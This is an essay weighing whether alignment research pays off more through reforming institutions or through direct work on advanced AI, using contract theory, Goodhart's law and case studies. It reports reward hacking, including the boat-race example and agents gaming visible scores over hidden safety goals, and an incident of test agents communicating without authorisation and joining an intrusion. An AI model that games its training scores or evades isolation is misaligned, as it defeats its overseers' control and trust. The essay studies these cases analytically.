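# Does Alignment Research Pay Off More on Today's Institutions or on Future AI?

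## What an alignment problem is, in institutions and in AI

An alignment problem is how to get a person, organisation or machine to pursue what the people it acts for want. Shareholders have this problem with the managers who run their company, voters with the officials they elect, and AI developers with the systems they train. Economists have studied the human cases for more than half a century. The machine case is newer, but it looks similar enough that some researchers propose working on both together through institutional work. This means research and reform aimed at incentive problems in existing markets, firms, governments and online platforms. Others think the effort should go into direct work, meaning research on the alignment of advanced AI. Advanced AI here means systems that equal or exceed people across most tasks and act with little supervision.

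An economist who knows how to design auctions could spend the next ten years on hospital payments or on methods for training AI, but would probably not do both well. Funders face the same choice about where to put their money. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a critical account from AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, puts the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy's support for alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. It also lists grants from OpenAI and a British project backed by governments, industry and private donors. AlgorithmWatch cites this funding as a sign that people who fear a catastrophe from superintelligence treat preventing it as an urgent priority.

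### Principals, agents and what they cannot see

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out with some freedom and some private knowledge. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) applies these terms to AI, with a human as the principal and the AI system as the agent.

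Much of the difficulty lies in what the principal cannot see. Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe. *Contract Theory* (2016), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper on the economics prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared that year, opens with car insurance. A driver with full cover has less reason to be careful, and the insurer cannot watch him drive, so policies usually leave the driver to pay part of any loss. Hidden information is a fact that one party knows before the deal and the other does not, such as a fault that the seller of a used car has noticed and the buyer has not. LaCroix adds non-verifiability. The homeowner and builder may both know that the cement was cheap, but the homeowner may be unable to prove it in court.

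The Academy's paper attributes the insurance problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. LaCroix argues that the conflict is not necessary, since an agent who shares the principal's aims can still do the wrong thing because it doesn't know a relevant fact. That seems right. His AI example is less convincing. He describes a system that has a perfectly specified objective but is misaligned because nobody can check its outputs. If such a system actually pursued the right objective, being hard to check would not make it harmful, though its users would lack a reason to trust it.

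Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested participants produce a chosen outcome. Rules are incentive compatible if honesty, or obedience, is each participant's best choice under them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) illustrates the difficulty of designing such rules with an example in which Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. Each knows only their own valuation, and a sale makes sense whenever Peter values the piano more than Erika does. Suppose that both name a price and, if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika then does best to name more than her true value, because a slightly higher figure loses her only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and raises the price in all the others. Peter names less than his true value for the same reason.

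If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best the two can do is trade whenever Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 0.25. They miss 7 in 16 of the sales that would have benefited both, although the rest capture about 84 per cent of the possible gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other rules can do better on average while leaving both parties free to walk away.

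Trouble can also come from an incomplete contract, an agreement whose terms do not cover every situation that may arise. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. Its terms do not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, or no court could establish the facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same gaps in an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour.

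A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. A school authority that cares about learning cannot observe it directly, so it uses test scores instead. If it pays teachers by those scores, they have a reason to spend less time on creativity and independent thinking, which are harder to test. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this situation in 1991 and found that a flat salary can produce a better balance of teaching than a bonus tied to test scores.

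### What hidden effort costs

In a simple example of hidden action, a principal owns a project that yields 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if he does not. Working takes time and effort that the agent values at 10. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, not whether the agent works. Both parties care only about their average gain, and the agent has no better offer elsewhere. Pay cannot be negative, so the agent never owes money after a failure.

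The principal should pay nothing for failure, because failure is more common when the agent is idle. Let *b* be the bonus for success. An agent who works expects 0.8*b* − 10, and an idle agent expects 0.4*b*. He works only if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, which means 0.4*b* ≥ 10, and so *b* ≥ 25.

At exactly 25 he is indifferent, and economists conventionally assume he works. For projects that either succeed or fail, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives this threshold as the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of success. Here that is 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25, a quarter of the project's value.

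The agent collects the bonus of 25 with probability 0.8, so his expected pay is 20. His work costs him 10, which leaves a surplus of 10. This surplus is the agency rent, the amount an agent gains above the cost of doing a task because the principal cannot fully observe or control the work. The rent is 10 because an idle agent offered the same bonus would still collect it with probability 0.4, for an expected pay of 10, and the principal has to leave a working agent at least as well off.

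If the principal could see the agent's effort, she could offer to pay 10 only if the agent worked. She would then keep 80 − 10 = 70.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Expected pay | Agent's gain after effort | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, agent idle | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Effort hidden, bonus of 25 | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Effort visible, payment of 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 70 |

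In this case, hidden effort only transfers 10 from the principal to the agent. With a less valuable project, it also destroys value. If success yields 40 instead of 100, work adds 16 on average and costs 10, so it is worth doing. But the principal would still have to pay 20 to obtain it, so she lets the agent idle, and the gain of 6 is lost. The bonus also rises steeply as effort becomes harder to detect in the results. If an idle agent succeeded with probability 0.7, the bonus would have to be 100, the whole value of the original project.

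The rent in the example comes from the floor on pay, as *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) explains for contracts of this type. Without the floor, the principal could pay 15 for success and charge 10 for failure. The gap would still be 25, so the agent would still work, but his expected pay would fall to exactly 10. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe another solution, which is to sell the agent the project. In the example, he would pay 70 at the start and keep whatever the project yields. The floor is a realistic assumption because few employees have that much money or could bear to lose it.

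### How an AI model gets its behaviour

Modern AI models learn their behaviour through training instead of having it programmed line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes the usual method, deep learning. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the model produces an output, an algorithm compares it with the training objective, and small adjustments to the weights make a better output more likely next time. Over many rounds, the network learns patterns that no engineer put there. Language models learn first from very large collections of text. Developers then train them further in a stage called post-training, an increasingly important source of new abilities.

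Much of post-training works by scoring the model's answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts the methods by where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then pushes the first model towards answers the second rates highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some developers replace the human judges with an AI model. For mathematics and code, they can use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. All of these scores are proxies. Human judges may reward an authoritative tone, an AI judge has biases of its own, and a check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

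A model's aims, meaning only the results its behaviour reliably tends towards, can therefore differ from its designers' aims in two ways. First, the score itself may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount that OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle targets that gave points without finishing the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system scores well on its training objective in a way its designers did not want.

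The score may also be right in every training case while the model learns something else that earns the same score. If an assistant's users were always correct in training, checking the facts and simply agreeing would score equally well, and the difference would show only when a user made a mistake. LaCroix writes that artificial agents have no inherent values, only programmed ones. This describes the scoring rule fairly but is too simple for the trained model, because developers program the training procedure and then have to find out what it has produced.

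### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching but lose that value when the scores become the goal.

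A made-up example shows how harder optimisation can make results worse. Suppose that the true quality of ordinary answers to a question is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that a judge scores them accurately. One answer in a thousand is impressive padding with a true quality of 2, which the judge scores at 12. Someone who draws ten answers and keeps the top scorer will nearly always get an ordinary answer with a quality of about 9. If they draw ten thousand and use the same judge, they will almost certainly get the padding, with a quality of only 2.

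Wang and colleagues describe the same process in AI training. Early on, higher scores mostly go with better answers. Stronger optimisation then leads the model to kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training, and for these the score and the true value diverge. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that the true reward inevitably declines when training optimises a proxy aggressively, and relates this result to a curve that Gao and colleagues had already observed in experiments.

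 In that curve, true quality rises at first and then falls as the optimisation continues.

The problem can appear even without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited simple simulated worlds that have a visible score and a hidden safety objective. Leading models earned high visible scores but did worse on the hidden objective, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. The paper concludes that such failures are a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. That fits the theory, though toy environments are limited evidence of how often they happen elsewhere.

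### Three meanings of payoff, and four positions

People who argue about whether alignment work is worthwhile often have different benefits in mind. They may mean benefits now, such as shorter hospital queues or less fraud, or help with advanced AI later. For institutional work, the useful measure of that later help is carry-over, which is the work's value for advanced AI divided by the value of the same amount of work done directly on advanced AI. If a year of direct work were worth 10 units and a year of institutional work were worth 2, carry-over would be 0.2.

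They may also mean the chance that either benefit is real. A reform can fail once people adapt to it, and a research programme can fail to address the danger it was meant to prevent. Critics who call the risk from advanced AI speculative are questioning this chance, so a larger estimate of the possible harm does not address their objection. A reform's success today also does not show that it will help with AI.

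There are four competing positions. The first is that alignment research should start with institutions, because work on today's markets, firms and governments does good immediately and builds knowledge that AI alignment will need. The second is that progress has to come from research on AI itself, because the hardest part of aligning advanced AI has no close counterpart in human institutions. The third is that law and competition can be expected to keep AI agents in check, much as they restrain self-interested people and companies. The fourth is that institutions are part of the AI danger, because firms and governments with bad incentives will decide which systems to build and how much power to give them.

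## The case for starting with markets, firms and governments

The case for putting institutions first rests on four premises:

1. Existing markets, firms and governments already pursue the wrong targets, and people suffer for it.
2. These failures have the same structure as failures of AI alignment, so understanding one helps with the other.
3. Researchers can test ideas on real institutions now, but cannot yet test them on advanced AI.
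4. Better institutions are worth having whatever happens with AI.

If institutions fail and better ones are worth having, reforming them makes sense even without AI. The case for spending money meant for AI alignment on reform also depends on the structure that institutions and AI share and on what researchers can learn from the tests.

The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research lab, comes closest to defending the whole argument. Its co-founder Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist known for his work on internet security, died in September 2022, and the AI entrepreneur Deger Turan took over, according to IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to 'course correct' AI development* (2023). Grietzer, a former research fellow at the institute, reports that Eckersley saw the danger from advanced AI as a radical extension of the dangers that market failures and misaligned corporations already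 pose (2024). Eckersley feared that competition would favour powerful AI systems that maximise profit at the expense of the public good, and he hoped to prevent this by changing the incentives around AI research.

### Institutions with the wrong targets

In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that companies told to maximise profit are already machines like the AI factory manager imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is told to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up monopolising the world's resources. His main example is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings they had planned for doctors. The people who might have restrained such a company often hold options on its stock, so they also gain from its pursuit of profit. Share-based pay is a standard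 way to align managers with shareholders, but if O'Reilly is right, it can make the company less aligned with the public.

Targets can also change as they pass from one institution to the next. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The platform measures this by daily active users, advertisers by ad impressions, and investors by quarterly revenue. Even if the platform found a better measure of connection, its investors would still reward revenue. Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time, because an AI system that perfectly obeyed such a platform would only pursue the distorted target more effectively.

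*A market is a neural network* argues that anyone who worries about AI taking over the world should be correspondingly worried about markets, because they have already done so. Competition rewards firms for finding whatever people cannot stop buying, whether or not it is good for them. The essay acknowledges that the results have been mostly good so far, since most of what people wanted was food, clothing, shelter and ways to communicate.

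Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to this kind of pessimism in *Liberalism Forever*. They defend market economies under democratic government as the best approach to the far future, and argue that writers who foresee permanent catastrophe underestimate how such societies have avoided similar predicted crises. This counts against O'Reilly's picture of a machine that nobody can restrain. It counts less against the premise itself, which requires only that institutions have harmful faults that someone could reduce. Liberal societies correct themselves partly through institutional work, in which people notice such faults and change the rules. The correction can also come late, as it did with Purdue, which eventually faced consequences, as O'Reilly notes, but only after most of the harm was done.

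### Whether a market has an objective

Eckersley set out the analogy with AI in a forum comment replying to a critic who accused the institute of having a political agenda. He wrote that some bad market outcomes can be thought of as missing components in the objective that markets systematically optimise. He wanted to add the missing incentives rather than dismantle markets. He also warned that taxes, subsidies, regulations and product labels have a significant chance of backfiring through Goodhart's law, and called these failures "deeply analogous to AI safety failures".

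Some economists and lawyers draw similar parallels. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likens AI reward functions to incomplete contracts, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did earlier. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who finds the AI alignment problem "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance".

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied to Eckersley that a market is a group of people who each pursue their own interests through voluntary trades, with no source code in which anyone could set an objective. Dai attributed bad outcomes to strategic interaction, which can stop these people from reaching a result they would all prefer.

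Suppose two factories share a river. Dumping waste saves a factory 3, but the dirty water costs each factory 2. Whatever its neighbour does, a factory gains 3 − 2 = 1 by dumping. If both dump, each saves 3 and loses 4, so each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had dumped. Dai's diagnosis fits this case. Both factories accurately pursue their own profit, and nobody gave either one a faulty objective.

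Eckersley's remedy also fits the factory example. A tax of 2 on dumping, equal to the harm done to the neighbour, turns the gain of 1 into a loss of 1, and both factories stop. The tax works much like adding a missing term to an objective. It can also fail in the way he described. If inspectors test only the water that leaves the factory's pipe, the owner can send the waste to the river by truck. A regulator's measure is therefore comparable to an AI system's training score, but the regulator can change only what factory owners gain or lose, whereas an AI developer can change the system itself by adjusting its weights.

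*Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* tries to make the comparison exact. It starts from backpropagation, which calculates how much each part of a neural network contributed to the final score by working backwards through the layers and multiplying the effects. Prices can carry information in the same way. If an extra loaf is worth 2 to a customer, a sack of flour makes 3 loaves and a sack of wheat makes half a sack of flour, then a sack of wheat is worth 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The post proves that, for a simple chain of firms, these prices equal the quantities backpropagation computes when the score is the total satisfaction of all consumers.

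The proof does not answer Dai, because it describes a market that works, and Eckersley's argument needs an analogy with markets that fail. In the model, goods flow in whatever direction raises total satisfaction. The author concedes that a proper justification would need game theory, with people who pursue their own objectives on limited budgets. These are the interactions that Dai blames for market failure.

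Even without pollution, a market need not behave as though it had one fixed objective. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which the AI researcher Nate Soares wrote after a conversation with Wentworth, imagines two traders. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. Whether the pair will trade mushrooms for a large quantity of peppers depends on which of them owns most of the goods. (The published arithmetic swaps the traders' holdings, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.) Soares answers that the market could still have consistent preferences about who gets what. Wentworth replies that it would still miss gains. Alice won't give up one pepper for Bob to gain two mushrooms, and Bob won't give up two mushrooms for Alice to gain three peppers. Yet the two deals together would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off.

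Soares says that sufficiently capable traders would take both deals and split the peppers, and he expects powerful AI systems not to pass up such gains. People in today's markets coordinate badly, so those markets may be a poor guide to groups of advanced AI systems that coordinate well. Wentworth still hopes to learn about AI from markets, and even from bacteria, but Soares does not see the relevance to alignment.

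The AI Objectives Institute has since come to doubt its own vocabulary. In his essay, Grietzer lists six separate problems that people call "the alignment problem", including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible and securing good long-term outcomes for society. He is wary of adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the list, because good institutional design does not consist of getting people to carry out a preconceived objective. He describes technical safety engineering and institutional reform as complementary. This position is sensible, but it gives up much of the claim that work on one can substitute for work on the other.

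### Institutions as the thing that aligns people

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, defends the shared structure in a way that avoids Dai's objection. In her account, institutions keep people aligned with one another, so her argument does not require markets to have objectives. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of her 2025 ICML talk, states that human societies achieve alignment by bringing behaviour into line with shared judgments about what is acceptable, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences.

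*Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because its training didn't cover vases. A worker paid a dollar a box walks around the vase. His contract doesn't cover vases either, but he knows he might have to pay for the damage, lose his job or damage his reputation. In effect, the surrounding institutions fill the gap in the contract.

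An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out the theory behind this, which Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. They ask why bystanders punish violations of norms and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. The punishment may be only criticism or a refusal to cooperate. A group also needs a shared way of sorting acts into acceptable and unacceptable, such as a supreme court or talk around a fire. Once bystanders reliably punish what the group has ruled out, self-interested members avoid doing it. The essay stresses that the model's agents are rational maximisers with no uniquely human attributes, so in principle it could apply to AI.

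This is the best argument for a common structure, though the model assumes that the group can identify an offender and that punishment leaves the offender worse off. AI agents may not meet either condition. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy or replace agents and run them under changing identities, which makes reputation less of a constraint. He proposes holding identifiable people or organisations responsible for what their agents do. But penalising the operator controls the agent only if the operator can control it, and giving the operator that control is the original alignment problem.

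Hadfield also co-wrote *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can learn a community's rules. In the experiment, a newcomer joined a debate between AI agents about difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden and deliberately silly rule, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke it, the others answered only "No response" instead of sharing their reasoning. The newcomer benefited from learning the rule, because access to the debate made its answers more accurate.

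Newcomers given only a memory of their last ten debates largely failed, even when a leading model powered them. Adding a component that worked out the rule and edited their replies helped, although the results varied widely with the type of rule and the model. Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents some meaningless habits as well as the real rule. The newcomers copied both, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Penalties for needless copying did not stop this. Children also copy needless actions, but less often when they have another explanation for the actions.

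The main newcomer was a small model, and later systems may do better. Still, the result points to a limit on what institutional work alone can achieve for AI. Courts and reputations guide people who can already tell what others will punish. Someone has to build this ability into AI systems, which is direct work on AI even if the idea comes from the study of institutions.

Human institutions also have limits. A listener at Hadfield's talk worried that institutions might become less and less connected to people as AI agents take part in them. Hadfield answered that AI systems can be aligned with human institutions without having any say in them. But she conceded that societies have failed to develop institutions that control very powerful companies.

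### A company as a test-bed

The forum post *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* makes the most literal proposal for testing ideas on institutions. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly what advanced AI means here.) It suggests taking a plan for aligning AI, asking how it would work in a company, and perhaps running a real company on it. This especially suits plans based on amplification, an approach proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In amplification, a supervisor gets more done by splitting a task among weaker assistants and combining their work. Hiring a team is a form of amplification, so a company is a special case of the plan.

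The post imagines a founder with an idea, an investor who wants a return and employees with mixed motives. In one example, an executive owns 1 per cent of the company. If she raises the company's value by 1 per cent, she gains 0.01 per cent of that value. If she instead takes over a colleague's 1 per cent stake through office politics, destroying 1 per cent of the company's value in the process, she gains 0.98 per cent, or 98 times as much. With other numbers, she does better by raising the company's value. Raising it by 5 per cent would earn her 0.05 per cent, while using politics to increase her stake to 1.1 per cent, at a cost of 5 per cent of the company's value, would earn her 0.045 per cent. The author admits to having no idea which numbers are realistic.

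In the discussion below the post, the author describes an employee who destroys documentation to become irreplaceable, and calls this employee a misaligned "mesa-optimizer", a term for a part of a trained system that pursues its own aim. Managers have long dealt with such people, so the management literature may contain lessons for AI.

One commenter imagined throwing a future paper on AI safety through a wormhole into a world without computers, and thought it probably wouldn't help the people there much in aligning their corporations. Many alignment techniques assume that developers can write a mathematical objective into the AI, monitor its internal thoughts or make copies of it, and a manager can do none of this to an employee. Some problems with people also don't carry over to AI. Getting a computer chip to add numbers correctly is trivial, but getting people to do so honestly is hard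 if the totals affect something they care about. People get bored, whereas an AI system may fit its training data too closely and produce useless predictions elsewhere.

The author replied that the aim had been to use companies to check alignment plans, not to learn how to run a business smoothly. Either a plan should also work on employees, or its designer should be able to explain clearly why it does not. The author accepted that many AI designs have no corporate counterpart and limited the claim to systems built from parts whose inner workings nobody can see. This is a retreat from the original post, which said that a solution to AI alignment should probably contain a way to run a company without its values drifting. In the discussion, the author denied having claimed anything so general.

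Testing alignment schemes on today's institutions is still useful, but only modestly. If a scheme for supervising opaque assistants fails as soon as the assistants are clever employees, its designer has learned something with little effort. A success would be much less informative. The worker in Hadfield's example avoids the vase because of law and reputation, and a company that runs well on a new scheme may be relying on the same pressures without anyone noticing. An AI system put in the workers' place might not respond to those pressures.

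The post also argued that researchers can experiment on companies when comparable experiments on AI are not safe. That advantage has shrunk. Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of AI agents different institutional rules and comparing the results, which would allow more control than any study of real companies. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes an artificial marketplace in which AI agents bid for the chance to act, and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. The agents develop specialised roles over time, and the marketplace's designers have used it for tasks in mathematics, finance and hardware design.

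These experiments support the idea that economics has something to offer AI research, but they also remove much of the reason to start with human companies. The safety concern remains. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

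### Useful whatever happens

The AI Objectives Institute argues in its research plans that its approach does not require accurate forecasts about AI. One of its projects, Talk to the City, uses a language model to sort detailed questionnaire answers into distinct points of view, so that officials can see where a population agrees and disagrees. The institute suggests using it for decisions in trade unions or to find out what people in refugee camps need. Such a tool could be valuable even if advanced AI were never built. The institute also expects better public deliberation to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe.

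Robustness to uncertainty is a real advantage, but it is easy to overstate. Eckersley's own warning that interventions can backfire applies here, and actual reforms have had mixed results. The effect on AI may not be good either. Grietzer notes that research on helping AI systems understand social situations may also make them better at deception and manipulation. Even a project that does some good in every possible future may produce little that applies to advanced AI.

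A better reason to fund this work may be that so few people do it. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, covers work above or below the level of a single AI system, including the AI Objectives Institute and the full-stack programme, and estimates that it occupies the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers. Institutional work as a whole is not so neglected. As Dai reminded Eckersley, economists already have a large literature on the failures of markets and governments. The gap is in connecting that literature to AI. A funder who accepts the argument because the work could help with advanced AI should probably pay economists to test their rules on AI agents before paying them to reform hospital payments.

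## What redesigning incentives has achieved, and where it has failed

Researchers have measured the results of several redesigned institutions, so there is evidence on whether institutional work does good now. How much credit the research deserves also depends on how long it took to reach practice, what delayed it, and how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

### Kidney exchange

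Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend willing to give one, but the donor's blood or tissue type is incompatible with theirs. Suppose a woman with blood type B has a husband with type A, while a man with type A in another town has a sister with type B. Neither donor can give to their own relative, but in a two-pair swap, the husband gives a kidney to the man and the sister gives one to the woman. Surgeons normally carry out all four operations at the same time, because nobody could force a donor to go ahead once their own relative had a kidney.

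A donor chain starts with someone who offers a kidney to a stranger and asks for nothing in return. The stranger's own donor then gives to the patient in another pair, and so on, until the last donor gives to someone on the waiting list for a kidney from a dead donor. The operations can be spread over weeks because each pair receives a kidney before giving one, as Microeconomic Insights' *Kidney Exchange* explains. If a donor backs out, the next pair misses that transplant but still has a kidney to offer in another exchange.

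American surgeons transplanted 6,419 kidneys from living donors in 2024, and 23.4 per cent of them came through exchanges, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. That is about 1,500 transplants, or one in eighteen of all kidney transplants in the country that year. The National Kidney Registry, which runs an exchange programme, reports 1,744 for the same year. This is more than the official figure for all exchanges, so the registry must include some donations that are categorised differently in the official data.

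The surgeon Felix Rapaport first proposed kidney exchanges in 1986, and South Korean surgeons carried out some in the early 1990s. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for organising them on a large scale, adapted from a 1974 paper about people trading houses. It had taken thirty years for anyone to apply that theory to kidneys, but the economists soon helped surgeons in New England set up a regional programme.

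The growth of kidney exchange depended on much practical work. American law forbids payment for organs, and until Congress amended it in 2007, hospitals could not be sure whether an exchange counted as payment. Programmes also had to arrange flights for kidneys and find ways for hospitals with different costs to pay one another. In *Kidney Exchange*, Ashlagi and Roth attribute much of the success to continued attention to such details.

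The hospitals' own incentives have been harder to fix. Suppose two patient-donor pairs at the same hospital, A and B, can swap kidneys with each other. A could instead swap with C, and B with D, two pairs at other hospitals. All four patients can get kidneys if the hospital enrols A and B with a national platform, but only two do if it arranges the swap itself. The hospital performs two transplants either way, and enrolling patients takes work, so it has little reason to enrol them.

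*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that hospitals arranged most exchange transplants themselves, and estimated that correcting the market's failures could raise the total by 30 to 63 per cent. Some hospitals had begun to enrol only the pairs that were hard to match. *Individual Rationality and Participation in Large Scale Multihospital Kidney Exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth) found that making full enrolment worthwhile for every hospital would sacrifice few transplants in almost every large pool. In the example, the platform can promise the hospital its two transplants and still arrange all four. The problem has probably eased since these studies. According to VoxEU, an economics website, all the national platforms together arranged about 400 transplants a year by 2014. The National Kidney Registry alone now reports more than four times as many.

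It is hard to say how many of the 1,500 transplants depended on economists. Surgeons invented the swap and would have arranged some anyway, and some recipients would have found another donor. NBER's *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, which summarizes work by Agarwal and colleagues, puts the number of exchange patients at about 800 a year in the late 2010s. That number has nearly doubled since then, but there were fewer living-donor transplants overall in 2024 than in 2019, when they peaked at 6,867. The pandemic explains part of the drop, and exchange may also have replaced some direct donations. If only a third of the exchange transplants were additional, that would still be 500 a year in one country. A kidney from a living donor also usually lasts longer than one from a dead donor.

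### School choice

Until 2005, Boston let families rank its public schools and tried to give as many children as possible their first choice. Each school started with the children who had ranked it first. If there were too many, it admitted those with the highest priority, which depended on things like having a sibling at the school, living nearby and a lottery number. The school then considered children who had ranked it second, but by that time a popular school was full.

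Suppose that three schools, North, South and East, have one place each. Maya and Tom both like North best and South second. Leo likes South best and North second. Tom has the highest priority at North, and Maya has the highest priority at South. If everyone is honest under Boston's old rule, Tom gets North, Leo gets South and Maya is left with East, even though she has higher priority than Leo at South. She would have got South if she had falsely ranked it first.

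Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, removes this trap by making every offer provisional until the end:

1. Each child applies to their first choice. North keeps Tom and rejects Maya, while South provisionally keeps Leo.
2. Maya applies to South. She has a higher priority than Leo, so South keeps her and rejects him.
3. Leo applies to North, which prefers Tom, and then to East, which has a place.

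Maya loses nothing by trying for North, because South will still consider her on equal terms afterwards. Later theorists proved that no child can get a better place by misreporting their preferences, whatever other families do, so the rule is incentive compatible for families. However, it does not create more good places, and Leo is worse off than before.

Some Boston parents understood the old system well. One parents' group advised its members to find a school they liked that was not oversubscribed and put it first. Others ranked schools honestly and did worse for it. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak, Roth and Sönmez examined the choices of 15,135 children. About 19 per cent had listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, a poor strategy under the old rule, and 27 per cent of those children got no assigned place. Abdulkadiroğlu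 and Sönmez had published a critique of the system in 2003, and the city voted to adopt deferred acceptance two years later, more than forty years after Gale and Shapley introduced the method.

New York's high schools made separate offers, so some children held several while others had none, and about 30,000 a year ended up at schools they had not listed. In 2003 the city asked Roth for advice and introduced a single match based on deferred acceptance. That number fell to about 3,000 in the first year, though part of the drop probably came from letting families list twelve programmes instead of five. A child who wanted to list more than twelve might still have done better by leaving out a programme they preferred.

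In *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (2017), Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak later estimated that New York's new system achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement over sending every child to a neighbourhood school. Coordinating the offers mattered far more than any further refinement of the algorithm. New York could therefore have had much of the benefit from any competent central system, without the theory of how to make it safe for families to rank schools honestly. That theory deserves more of the credit in Boston, which already had a central system.

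### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, who could win business by being lenient. An average audit cost 24,000 rupees, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some of them.

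*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

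The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors had wrongly reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

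The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the treated plants than in the others. This difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, describes the effect as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants, which makes it sound more uniform than it was.

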